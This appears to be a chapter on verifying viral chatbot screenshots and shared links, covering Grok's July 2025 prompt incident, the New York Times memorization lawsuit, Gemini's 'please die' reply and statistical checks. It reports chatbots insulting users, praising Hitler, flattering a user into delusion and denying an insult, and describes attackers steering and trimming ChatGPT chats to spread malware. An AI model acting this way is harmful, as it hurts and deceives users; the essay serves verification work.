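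Part of the cause was public. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend with an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) found another instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". An X user who saw only a screenshot of a Grok reply would have had no reason to connect it with either instruction.

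xAI later gave a more complicated explanation. In a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, the company said a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally added old, deprecated instructions to Grok's context. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot on X. According to eWeek, one of them told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending the politically correct. Others told Grok to match the tone and language of the posts it was answering.

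That last instruction, to match a post's tone, would push Grok toward a hateful reply if someone tagged it in a hateful post. A screenshot cropped to the reply would hide the post that set the tone, and a defender of Grok could fairly point that out. But xAI had given Grok that instruction and deployed it on a network where people were bound to tag it in hateful posts.

xAI blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying language model, as The Decoder reports. The distinction matters to engineers, who can change a prompt in minutes but may need weeks to retrain a model. It matters much less to the people who read Grok's posts, because xAI supplied both the prompt and the model.

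The prompt probably doesn't fully explain Grok's praise for Hitler. It permitted Grok to offend people, but a model that was very reluctant to praise Hitler might have followed the same instructions by merely being rude. Czopek concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on likely played a role too. One way to test this would be to give several other models the July instructions and the same X threads, then compare the replies.

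Outsiders also had to take xAI's word about the accident. If its account is accurate, anyone who checked Grok's public instructions on July 8 would have seen only some of the instructions in force. After the incident, xAI began publishing the new system prompt on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This helps, but another faulty update could still add instructions that don't appear in the published prompt.

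When someone blames a bad output on hidden text, it matters who wrote the text and what it asked for. A student who writes "Insult me" and gets an insult has little to complain about. If the developer's own instructions cause the insult, everyone who uses the product may be exposed to it, and a user with an empty memory and default settings can't avoid it.

### How repeated tries turn a rare output into a likely one

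A person can also get a bad output with no special context at all, by asking again until the model produces one. Let p be the chance that a single attempt gives a bad output. The chance that one attempt goes well is then 1 - p. If the attempts don't affect one another, the chance that k attempts all go well is 1 - p multiplied by itself k times, or (1 - p)^k. In every other case there is at least one bad output, so:

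chance of at least one bad output in k attempts = 1 - (1 - p)^k

If a chatbot has a 1% chance of insulting a student each time they ask for homework help, a student who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of being insulted at least once, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. After 500 attempts, the chance is above 99%. At ten seconds each, 500 attempts take less than an hour and a half by hand, and a script could run them unattended.

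| Chance of a bad output on each attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |

The table also shows why we can learn so little about p from a screenshot when we don't know k. Suppose one chatbot insults students in 1% of attempts and another in 0.01%. If a student asks each of them once, the first is 100 times as likely to produce an insult. If the student asks each of them 500 times, the first is only about 20 times as likely to produce at least one (99% against 5%). With 50,000 attempts, both are almost certain to produce one, so a screenshot of an insult gives no useful information about which chatbot is ruder, even if it is genuine.

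The same screenshot is much more useful with an honest count of attempts, though the estimate is still imprecise. Suppose the student reports getting the first insult on the 100th attempt and stopping there. The best single estimate of p is 1%, but one insult is very little data, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 3.7%. To narrow that range, the student would have to keep trying after the first insult and count any others.

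The formula assumes that every attempt has the same p, but real attempts often don't. Someone trying to provoke a chatbot will usually change the wording after each failure and keep whatever brought it closer to the insult. The chance then rises with each attempt, so the person will probably need fewer attempts than the formula predicts. The assumption is more reasonable for regenerated replies, because the context normally stays the same. If a developer has set the model to give nearly identical answers every time, 100 attempts may be little more likely to produce the insult than one.

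The attempts also needn't come from one person. If a million people each ask a question once and the chance of a terrible answer is one in a million, there's a 63% chance that at least one of them gets it. That person can truthfully say that they asked only once and did nothing to provoke the answer, but for a popular chatbot, this doesn't show that the answer is common.

### The New York Times and OpenAI

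How much repeated tries matter depends on what someone wants to prove. This question is part of the lawsuit The New York Times filed in December 2023 against OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to build AI products. According to Fortune (2024), the complaint included examples of OpenAI's chatbot reproducing chunks of Times articles almost verbatim. Many of these examples were in an attachment called Exhibit J.

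OpenAI answered in January 2024 that the New York Times seemed to have manipulated its prompts, often by including lengthy excerpts of the articles. It wrote that its models don't typically behave that way even with such prompts, so the Times had probably either told the model to reproduce the text or "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts". A month later, OpenAI moved to dismiss parts of the case. In the motion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), it alleged that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products, and that this person had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get "highly anomalous results".

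The Times called the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024). The newspaper said it had simply given GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of its articles, and that the exhibit showed this. This reply describes the prompts but doesn't give the number of attempts, so both accounts could be true. Someone could have typed the openings of articles tens of thousands of times and kept the best results.

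Even if OpenAI was right about the number of attempts, the examples could still be strong evidence that the model had memorized Times articles, because a model can't realistically reproduce a long passage word for word by luck. If a model had never seen an article but could guess each next word correctly half the time, which is a generous assumption, its chance of guessing 100 words in a row would be 0.5^100, or about one in a million trillion trillion. Fifty thousand attempts would still leave the chance negligible. This argument applies only to text that wasn't already in the prompt, so OpenAI's charge about lengthy excerpts is more important here than its charge about the number of tries.

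OpenAI had conceded that such reproduction occurs, calling it a "rare bug" that the company was working to eliminate. The examples are much weaker evidence that ordinary users often receive Times articles from ChatGPT. Selected examples can't settle that claim, because assessing it depends heavily on knowing the number of attempts and the wording of the prompts.

The examples helped keep the lawsuit going. At an early stage of a case, an American judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein found that the plaintiffs' "numerous examples", together with their allegations of widely publicized cases, supported a plausible inference that users of the products were infringing copyright.

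In March 2026, more than two years after the complaint, OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind the Times's Exhibit J and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Even with its own servers, lawyers and a court to appeal to, OpenAI was in much the same position as someone looking at a viral screenshot, because it had the successful attempts and still wanted to see the failed ones.

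The court obtained a large sample of ordinary chats, which almost never accompanies a viral post. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) states that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim reproductions, or about one per 830,000 conversations. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. The longest passages mentioned in the memorandum were 29 and 43 words.

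Those figures support OpenAI's claim that this rarely happens in ordinary use. They don't measure how likely ChatGPT is to reproduce an article for someone who types in its opening sentence, because most of those 20 million conversations were presumably about something else. Even at that rate of 24 in 20 million, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 reproductions.

Both sides also ran experiments with prompts of their own choosing:

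- OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no reproduction in more than 68,000 outputs.
- The same expert then used adversarial prompts, meaning prompts designed to draw out the text, on 19 articles. After more than 9,400 prompts, the models had reproduced an average of 2.3% of the content.
- The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, some of them on models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users can't reach. OpenAI says they got partial reproductions of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of the text of each.

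OpenAI presents that last result as proof that extracting an article is hard even with extreme effort. But the Times alone is suing over about six million articles, according to PPC Land. If models had memorized parts of anywhere near 2.6% of those, that would be more than 100,000 articles. The same experiment can support the claim that extraction is rare if one counts prompts, or that it affects a great many articles if one counts articles.

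All of these figures come from OpenAI's own brief, even those it attributes to the other side's experts, and the publishers dispute whether the underlying records are complete. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July 2026, the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. If the deleted conversations were more likely than others to contain reproduced articles, the rate of one in 830,000 would be too low.

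In September 2026, both sides asked Stein to decide central issues without a trial. The publishers' motion leaves out their claims about OpenAI's outputs for now, because they want a decision on sanctions first. The main question has become whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, which American law permits without a license. Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals on November 6. In the related lawsuit by book authors, The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported in late November that the written arguments were complete and the court would schedule a hearing. Stein has not yet ruled on fair use in either case.

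### Excerpts from long chats

Someone who wants a bad answer can search a long chat they already have instead of regenerating responses. The students in Jain and colleagues' experiment sent an average of 90 messages. If each answer had a 1% chance of being embarrassing, a conversation of that length would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one. A person who posts only that answer has selected it from 90, as they would have by regenerating a response 89 times.

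A phone screen holds perhaps 200 words, or just under 300 tokens. The average student's conversation was about 34,000 tokens long, so a screenshot of it would show less than 1% of the text. The rest could all be in the model's context, and although it may be irrelevant, the experiment with unrelated conversations suggests that even irrelevant text can change an answer.

The simple formula is less reliable for answers within one chat than for regeneration, because each answer becomes part of the context that influences the next. Once a chatbot has agreed to play a cruel teacher, or has called a user's idea brilliant, it is more likely to continue in the same way. An answer from late in a chat can therefore be very unusual for the model even if it is typical of that chat.

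A cropped chat can mislead readers in different ways, depending on which messages are missing. The messages above an answer may include a request for it, such as the student's instruction to play the meanest teacher in the world, and the messages below may include a correction. If the chatbot insults the student and apologizes in its next answer, the insult still happened, but a reader who sees only the insult may think the chatbot never apologized. A person can also post two screenshots side by side and leave out the messages between them. Such a gap is harder to hide if each screenshot repeats the last line of the one before, so a careful poster can include that overlap, along with the first message and the total number of messages.

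The full chat can also make the chatbot look worse than a screenshot does. Jain and colleagues mention a man who became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. A screenshot of one compliment about his mathematics would probably look harmless, and a reader would have to read many hours of the conversation to see the compliments accumulate.

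They also mention a psychiatric patient whom ChatGPT told that he could jump from a 19-story building and fly if he believed strongly enough. A screenshot of that answer alone would be alarming. The earlier messages might show that he had asked for fantasy fiction, or that ChatGPT had been encouraging a delusion for weeks. In the second case, the screenshot would leave out the worst of the conversation.

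## What a shared-conversation link proves

A shared link can show much of the conversation that a screenshot leaves out. When someone presses the share button, the chatbot company's server saves a copy of the chat and gives it a web address on the company's site. Anyone who opens the link gets the text from that server. The student in the homework example could still rewrite the chatbot's answer in their browser, but a reader who opened the link would see the polite original.

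In *Feature Request to OpenAI*, a forum user proposed a button that would attach a digital signature to a conversation, after watching a presenter show an obviously doctored ChatGPT screenshot. The user considered the request fulfilled when OpenAI introduced shared links, writing, "Now the authenticity of chatGPT's output can be proved!" A shared link comes close to proving that ChatGPT produced the text, but it is much weaker evidence of why ChatGPT produced it.

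### What each company's links include

A shared ChatGPT conversation can include the message history, images and uploaded files, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. But the user can share a single response instead. If the student asked the chatbot to play the meanest teacher in the world, they could share only the insult. The link would be genuine but would mislead readers as a cropped screenshot does.

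A link from a personal ChatGPT account shows a snapshot of the conversation, so later messages don't appear unless the owner updates it. The address usually stays the same after an update, and the owner can also change the title, according to OpenAI's *How to Update a Shared Link*. Two people who open the same link a week apart may see different versions of the conversation. If the owner deletes the chat or their account, the link stops working. Only members can open links from company and school workspaces, so the public can't use those links to check a screenshot.

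OpenAI doesn't show custom instructions to people who open a shared link, and memory isn't on its list of what a shared conversation can include. If the student had set the custom instruction "Insult me whenever I ask for help with homework", they could share the entire chat and readers would see only an equation followed by an insult.

A Claude link is harder to crop. It shows every message up to the moment of sharing, along with any artifacts (small apps and other items Claude builds), according to Anthropic's *Share and unshare chats*. But it leaves out attached files and the raw data Claude retrieves from connected tools, either of which could contain an instruction to be cruel. Owners can turn off a link at any time, according to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, and people on Team and Enterprise plans can't create public links. Updating a shared chat replaces the old snapshot,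 and deleting the chat removes it, according to Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people*.

Gemini users can share either an entire chat or one prompt with its response. Google's description of this feature dates from when the paid version was called Gemini Advanced, so some details may have changed. The shared copy stays the same even if the owner edits or continues the chat. Google deletes the link after six months by default, or earlier if any part of the chat is deleted. Users can also build "Gems", which are versions of Gemini with saved custom instructions. A link to a chat with a Gem shows the Gem's name, but the owner chooses whether to include its instructions, so a reader who sees only the name knows the instructions were left out.

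xAI has published much less about Grok's links. xAI (2025) explains how to create and revoke them, but not whether they show custom instructions, memory or the model version. The same FAQ mentions that a user can tell Grok to be "unhinged", which may make it offensive. If the user did this in the chat itself, a reader of the full conversation could see it. xAI doesn't explain whether a reader would also see a persona that the user had picked from a menu.

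Some shared pages also contain the model's name and the time of each message. For *SHARECHAT* (2025), Yan, Nguyen and colleagues used a program to collect 142,808 shared conversations. They extracted a model version from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok pages, and message times from ChatGPT and Grok pages. They got neither from Claude pages, though they plan to add creation times later. Some of this information may be in the page's code, where an ordinary reader wouldn't notice it.

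A model version recorded by the company is better evidence of which model was used than the chatbot's own statement, which misled people in the "seventeen" clip. A date is also useful because it would show, for example, whether a Grok chat took place during the 16 hours in July 2025 when xAI's faulty update was live.

Yan and colleagues also found "thinking blocks", which contain text the model writes while working out its answer, on Claude and Grok pages. If the model had received a hidden instruction to insult the student, that instruction might show up in its thinking, though models don't always write down what influenced them.

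None of the four companies lists discarded answers among the contents of a shared link. The student could regenerate the reply 40 times, then share a chat that shows only one question and one insult. Even if the chat's owner is honest, they may struggle to show the other attempts. In *Urgent regression* (2026), a ChatGPT user complained that the arrows leading to earlier versions of edited messages and regenerated answers kept disappearing from their account.

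| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the chat? | All of it or one response | All messages up to sharing | All of it or one prompt and response | A conversation, with no further detail |
| Attached files? | Sometimes | No | Images, at least | Not stated |
| Custom instructions? | No | Not stated | A Gem's name, and its instructions if the owner agrees | Not stated |
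| Memory? | Not listed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Discarded answers? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Model version in the 2025 collection? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Message times in the 2025 collection? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Can the owner update the copy? | Yes | Yes | No | Not stated |

### The insult in a Turkish coding chat

ChatGPT's shared pages have at some point carried a warning when custom instructions were active. A participant in *Bug when editing the first prompt in a continued conversation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, wrote that the warning stayed with a conversation even if someone copied and reshared it. OpenAI's current help pages on sharing don't mention such a warning, so a page without one today may still come from a conversation that used custom instructions.

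The warning mattered in another forum thread, *A bug or Custom instruction?*. Someone had posted on a popular Turkish website that ChatGPT insulted them at random while they were debugging code, then repeatedly denied it. The insult was in Turkish, obscene and racist. The post included a shared link to the chat, titled "Navigation Error Troubleshooting Guide".

A forum user asked how to tell whether custom instructions or a bug had caused the insult. Another replied that the page would have had a notice at the top if custom instructions had been used, and that this page had none. The first user then posted the insult with a translation and its message ID, which identifies a single message within a chat.

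A third participant apparently mistook the message ID for the address of a shared chat and suggested that the owner had deleted the original, adding that people might do that once the disclaimer about custom instructions had exposed them. The first user pointed out that the link was in the opening post. Someone then tagged two accounts that apparently belonged to OpenAI employees and suggested they investigate. The thread contains no explanation from OpenAI.

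The link made fabrication very unlikely, so the forum could discuss why ChatGPT had written the insult rather than whether it had. If the warning worked as the participants believed, its absence was also good evidence against custom instructions, but not against regeneration. Anyone could have read the chat from the top to look for an earlier request for abuse, and the participants don't mention one. ChatGPT's denials add little, because a model trained to be polite may deny an insult whether or not it wrote one. OpenAI could probably have learned more by using the message ID to find its own record.

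The mix-up over the ID also shows how easily people can take a missing page as a sign of guilt. An owner may delete a chat for privacy without realizing that this also disables the link, and a Gemini link may have expired.

### "Please die"

In November 2024, a shared link helped establish that Gemini had told a student to die. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about aging adults. Inquirer's *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* dates the chat to November 13 and reports that one question was how older people can earn money after retirement. Gemini answered several questions normally, but after Reddy brought up parentless households, it called him a burden on society and ended with "You are a stain on the universe. Please die. Please."

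Reddy's sister Sumedha, who was next to him, posted about it on Reddit. According to Information Age, she included screenshots and a working link, so strangers could read the homework questions that came before the threat. A screenshot of the last message would not have shown whether Reddy had asked for a villain's speech earlier in the chat.

Google didn't dispute that Gemini had written the message. In CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, the company called it one of the "non-sensical responses" that language models sometimes give, and said that it violated Google's policies and that the company had acted to prevent similar ones. Google's response is even stronger evidence of authenticity than the link, because the company would have gained from exposing a fake, as it had tried to do with the AI Overviews screenshots six months earlier.

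Some people on Reddit and other forums suggested that Reddy had triggered the response deliberately, altered the output, or used prompt injection (slipping instructions to a model inside other text). Reddy said he had done nothing to provoke it. CBS News asked Google whether someone could manipulate Gemini into such a response, but Google did not answer that question.

The link and Google's statement make it unlikely that the output was altered. A hidden instruction is harder to rule out, but if Google had found one in its records, its statement would probably have mentioned it instead of taking the blame. Google also doesn't let people continue a shared chat that was made with a Gem, and other people did continue this one. If that rule already applied in November 2024, Reddy hadn't used a Gem.

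The attempts to continue the chat produced more hostile text. PPC Land reports that when one user replied "But I don't want to", Gemini wrote that it would be best for everyone if the user died. Gemini then offered several drafts of each answer, and screenshots showed more than one hostile draft before it gave a message about crisis support. The article is inconsistent about whether all three drafts were hostile or only the first two.

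We can learn little from these replies about what caused the original threat, because the threat was already in Gemini's context when people continued the chat. A better test would be to resend Reddy's last question from a different account, with the earlier homework questions in place but without the threat. If Gemini made the threat again, we could explain it without assuming anything hidden in Reddy's settings.

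One user may have repeated Reddy's question, though PPC Land doesn't make clear whether they were doing that or replying to the threat. The user wrote that the hostile responses occurred "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space" (an extra space at the end of the message), and that waiting or changing accounts seemed to fix the problem. PPC Land also calls the incident "independently verified", although it cites only posts and screenshots from X.

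Niusha Shafiabady, a researcher at the Australian Catholic University, gave Information Age an ordinary explanation, which is that Gemini had failed to answer the question and had instead produced something based on the conversation's negative theme. That fits the visible chat but leaves much unexplained, because most chats about the problems of old age don't end with the chatbot wishing the user dead.

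Google also told Information Age that the threat appeared to be an isolated incident and that it was working to disable "further sharing or continuation of this conversation". Google said this was to protect users, which is plausible because people were getting more hostile messages by continuing the chat. But it would also have stopped outsiders from running the most useful test, which shows that the company under suspicion controls the evidence in a shared link.

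### Can a shared link be doctored?

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched X for incidents of AI deception. Their paper, *Scheming in the wild* (2026), describes public share links as highly reliable evidence because they "cannot be doctored or faked". This is mostly true of the words in a chatbot's answer, since the owner of a chat has no ordinary way to edit an answer on the company's server. But criminals have already shown that it isn't true of the whole page.

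In December 2025, the security company Kaspersky described advertisements that led Mac users to a genuine ChatGPT shared conversation. It looked like an installation guide for ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, but anyone who followed it installed software that steals passwords. According to Kaspersky (2025), the attackers had steered ChatGPT into writing the guide and then trimmed the conversation so that only the instructions remained. Readers of the shared page saw text that ChatGPT had written, but they could not see how the attackers had obtained it.

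*LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026) describes another campaign, which used a shared page on ChatGPT's real domain to display a false outage notice instead of a conversation. The notice told visitors to download an app, which was malware. The attackers had designed the notice and used a ChatGPT feature to display it. Visitors who knew what the buttons at the top of the page meant could tell that the notice was fake. The attackers didn't have to break into OpenAI, as eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* points out.

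The name on a shared page can be false too. Maharaj found shared Claude chats presented as installation guides from "Apple Support". *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the shared Claude conversations that appeared in Google's search results in July 2026 contained explicit material and was labeled "shared by Anthropic". The article doesn't identify who shared it. Given the Apple example, it seems at least as likely that a user chose that name as that Anthropic shared the conversation.

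It isn't clear whether OpenAI has stopped the false notices. The campaign was still active when Maharaj wrote about it on May 29, 2026, and an Azerbaijani government site warned of it in *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026). OpenAI advises people on its sharing help page to check the domain and open only links from senders they trust, but it doesn't mention a fix. The page does help distinguish the false notice from a shared conversation, because links to conversations have "/share/" after the domain, while the notice had "/s/", which OpenAI now lists as the form for scheduled tasks. This check wouldn't have exposed the steered installation guide, because it was a real conversation. OpenAI can't easily prevent that kind of abuse while it lets people share a single response.

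These criminals steered and trimmed chats to spread malware. Someone who wanted a shocking example of chatbot misbehavior could do the same with much less effort, so a shared conversation is easy to stage even though the link is hard to fabricate.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues partly allow for this. They list false claims about an incident's context as a separate risk from doctored screenshots, and they had their AI classifier give lower scores to posts with unclear context. The lower scores help when something looks odd, but they can't help much when a chat looks ordinary because the custom instruction behind it is invisible.

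Some readers are too skeptical of shared links. In October 2024, an X user proposed a Community Note (a correction written by users) on a post about ChatGPT that included links. In the note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), the writer argued that links alone don't prove authenticity, because someone could have hidden instructions in ChatGPT's memory. The writer tried the questions in a temporary chat without memory, got "Yes" both times, and concluded that the post was "likely fake". The point about memory is correct, but a different answer in a new chat could also come from random sampling or from a memory that nobody had planted. "Fake" also suggests that ChatGPT never wrote the words, which the links made very unlikely.

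### Using a link as evidence

| Question | What a working link on the company's site contributes |
|---|---|
| Did the company's chatbot write these words? | Nearly settles it, if the page is a conversation |
| Did the user ask for the answer earlier in the chat? | Settles it only if the link covers the whole chat; files may still be missing |
| Which model wrote it, and when? | Narrows it, if the page includes a model version or dates |
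| Were custom instructions or memory involved? | Usually leaves it open; a warning or a Gem's name would be a clue |
| How many answers did the user discard? | Leaves it open |
| Who shared the chat? | Leaves it open; a displayed name may be false |
| How often does the chatbot do this? | Leaves it open |

Someone who posts a screenshot without a link may have an innocent reason. They may not want strangers to read the rest of the chat, or their work account may not allow public links. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also note that screenshots can show AI agents acting outside chatbot conversations, where there may be nothing to share. A missing link is more suspicious if the owner has already published the whole chat but refuses to provide a link and doesn't explain why.

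The first step in checking a shared-conversation link is to open it and look at the domain in the browser's address bar, because the link's visible text can differ from its actual address. A screenshot of the shared page is no substitute for opening the link. Nobody should follow download instructions or run commands from a shared page, even on the right domain.

The next step is to read the conversation from the first message, since a reader who skips to the shocking answer can easily miss a request for role-play. If the page begins in the middle of an exchange, refers to a file that isn't there, or contains a single response, the reader can ask the owner for their custom instructions, the number of attempts they made, and a link to the whole chat.

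Anyone relying on a link should archive it early, before the owner updates or deletes it. A public archive service is better than a personal screenshot because the service fetches the page from the company's site and records the date, so later readers don't have to trust the person who saved it. Yan and colleagues found their links through one such service, the Internet Archive. Whoever saves the page should check that the copy includes the conversation, since some chat pages load their text in a way that archives fail to capture. For ChatGPT, a reader can also continue the conversation, which saves a private copy to their own account. That copy remains even if the owner deletes the link.

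Archiving can harm the person who shared the chat. Nolan reports that the Claude conversations that appeared in Google's results included names, home addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The owners could turn off their links, but Anthropic can't remove copies from other sites. If a chat contains details like these, it's better to keep a private copy and ask the owner before putting anything in a public archive.

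## Rerunning prompts, checking records and proving where a text came from

Many viral screenshots come without a shared link, and even a working link doesn't show custom instructions or discarded answers. The obvious next step is to type the same prompt into the same chatbot. Anyone can do this in a minute, so people often reply to a viral post that the chatbot didn't do it for them, but these replies are usually very weak evidence against the screenshot.

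### Rerunning the prompt

A rerun is most useful when it reproduces the reported behavior. If a stranger with a new account and default settings types the homework question and the chatbot calls them an idiot, it hardly matters whether the first student edited the screenshot. The chatbot does insult people over simple algebra, even without a hidden instruction. The stranger could be lying too, so the evidence is much stronger when several people who don't know one another get the insult and post links to it.

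A rerun that reproduces a strange answer can still mislead if the chatbot searches the web. Once the answer has gone viral, articles about it appear in search results, and the chatbot may repeat the answer because those articles are in its context.

A rerun can fail to reproduce a real screenshot for many reasons, including chance. If the chatbot insults 1% of students, ten reruns will all produce polite answers about 90% of the time. Ten polite answers are therefore likely whether the screenshot is real or forged.

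The person who reruns a prompt usually also has a different context. Jain and colleagues' experiment showed that a memory profile can greatly change a model's answers, so someone checking from an account with no saved memory would often fail to reproduce a genuine screenshot. Programmers often rerun prompts through an API, the connection a company provides for other people's software. This leaves out the system prompt of the company's own app.

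The model may also have changed. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update so flattering that users complained, and within days the company said it had gone back to an earlier version, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Anyone who saw a screenshot taken while the update was live and tried its prompt in mid-May was testing a different version under the same product name. OpenAI announced that reversal, but a company can also change a model or its system prompt without telling anyone.

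A failed rerun is weaker evidence against a screenshot once the post has gone viral, because publicity gives the company a reason to fix the fault, as happened with Google's AI Overviews. By the time most people hear about a bad answer, the company may already have fixed it.

### How much a run of clean answers rules out

A long run of clean answers does rule something out, and we can work out how much. As before, the chance that n attempts all go well is (1 - p)^n, where p is the chance of a bad answer on each. Let's call a clean run surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The largest p that would not make the run surprising is the one for which:

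(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), which is about -3. When p is small, ln(1 - p) is almost the same as -p, so:

upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if something doesn't happen in n tries, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The approximation is poor for very small n, so the first rows of this table use the exact formula.

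| Attempts, all clean | Upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million |

Rerunning a prompt is a good way to refute a claim that a chatbot "always" does something, but a hopeless way to refute a claim that it did something once. Three polite answers to the same prompt don't even rule out a chatbot that insults half the students who use it. After 300 polite answers, the rate of insults is probably under 1%, but that could still mean up to 1,000 insults in 100,000 homework questions.

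The limit also applies only to the context tested. After 300 clean runs from an empty account, we still don't know how the chatbot behaves for users whose saved memory is full of jokes about insults.

The limit also depends on what we count as a try. In The New York Times's lawsuit, OpenAI's expert asked about some 710 randomly chosen articles and found no reproduction in more than 68,000 outputs. If we set n to 68,000, the limit is about one output in 23,000. But many of those outputs concerned the same article, and asking 96 questions about one article doesn't show whether the model has memorized another. To estimate the share of articles the models will readily reproduce, we set n to 710, which gives a limit of about 0.4%.

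If a rerun produces the insult, it's worth running the prompt more times. Someone who decides in advance to make 300 attempts and gets three insults can report a rate of about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. That is far more information than the original post could provide, even if the post was honest.

### Testing the text itself

When nobody can reproduce an answer, we can still check whether its wording resembles the chatbot's. This works well for long texts. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

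Much of the difference between the models is in their word choice. Accuracy hardly fell when the researchers shuffled the words of each answer into random order, and it stayed above 90% when another model had rephrased or translated the text. The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy, presumably because some models often open with words such as "Certainly!" Accuracy improved with longer texts and began to level off at about 256 tokens. When the researchers told four smaller open models to keep their answers under 100 words, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%.

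The message "A ten-year-old could do this. Stop wasting my time, idiot." is still much shorter than a hundred words, and length isn't the only problem.

 

The classifier has no option for human-written text, so it always picks one of its five chatbots. A forger can also change one sentence of a long, authentic answer into an insult. The classifier would then correctly name the chatbot from the rest of the answer but miss the forged sentence. Or the forger can ask the chatbot to play a cruel teacher and paste the result into an ordinary chat, and the style will match because the model wrote it.

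The test can also reject an honest user's screenshot. A model that insults a student is writing unusually, and a classifier trained on its everyday answers may not recognize the text. Style also doesn't help much in telling closely related models apart. Sun and colleagues got only 59.8% accuracy on four sizes of the same Qwen model, where guessing would give 25%.

Anyone who can run the model can also calculate how likely it was to write the disputed words by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the tokens in the screenshot. The result is always tiny. If each of the insult's roughly 15 tokens had a 30% chance, the whole insult would have a chance of about one in 70 million, as would an equally predictable compliment. The number is useful only in a comparison, for example between two models that might have written the text. It also depends on the context. An insult that is nearly impossible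 on default settings may be quite likely after "Insult me whenever I ask for help with homework", so a low probability can't distinguish a forgery from a real reply to a hidden instruction. Outsiders usually can't do the calculation at all for a closed chatbot.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the company adds on purpose. Google uses one called SynthID-Text in Gemini. In a simplified version, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, then slightly favors one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favored half.

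Suppose a watermarked model picks from the favored half 60% of the time, while other text does so 50% of the time by chance. A 300-token answer from the model would have about 180 favored tokens instead of 150, and unmarked text would reach 180 only about once in 3,000 tries. A 15-token insult would have about nine instead of seven or eight, but unmarked text reaches nine about 30% of the time. The pattern is also weaker where the model has little choice of words, as in "x = 5". Even a clear watermark would only show that the text came from the model, not whether the user staged the exchange.

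### The full export of Allan Brooks

A user's full data export, a file of their conversations downloaded from the company, is much better evidence than a screenshot. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's personal exports also list the user's shared links with the matching conversation IDs, so someone with both a link and the export can find the whole conversation even if the shared page shows only part of it. People with ChatGPT Business accounts can't export their data.

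The best-known export is from Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto whose 300-hour conversation Jain and colleagues mention. In May 2025, he asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next three weeks, it convinced him that he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the internet's encryption and power a levitation beam. After he broke free of the delusion, he gave The New York Times all of his ChatGPT conversations. In over 5,000 exchanges, he had written 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million.

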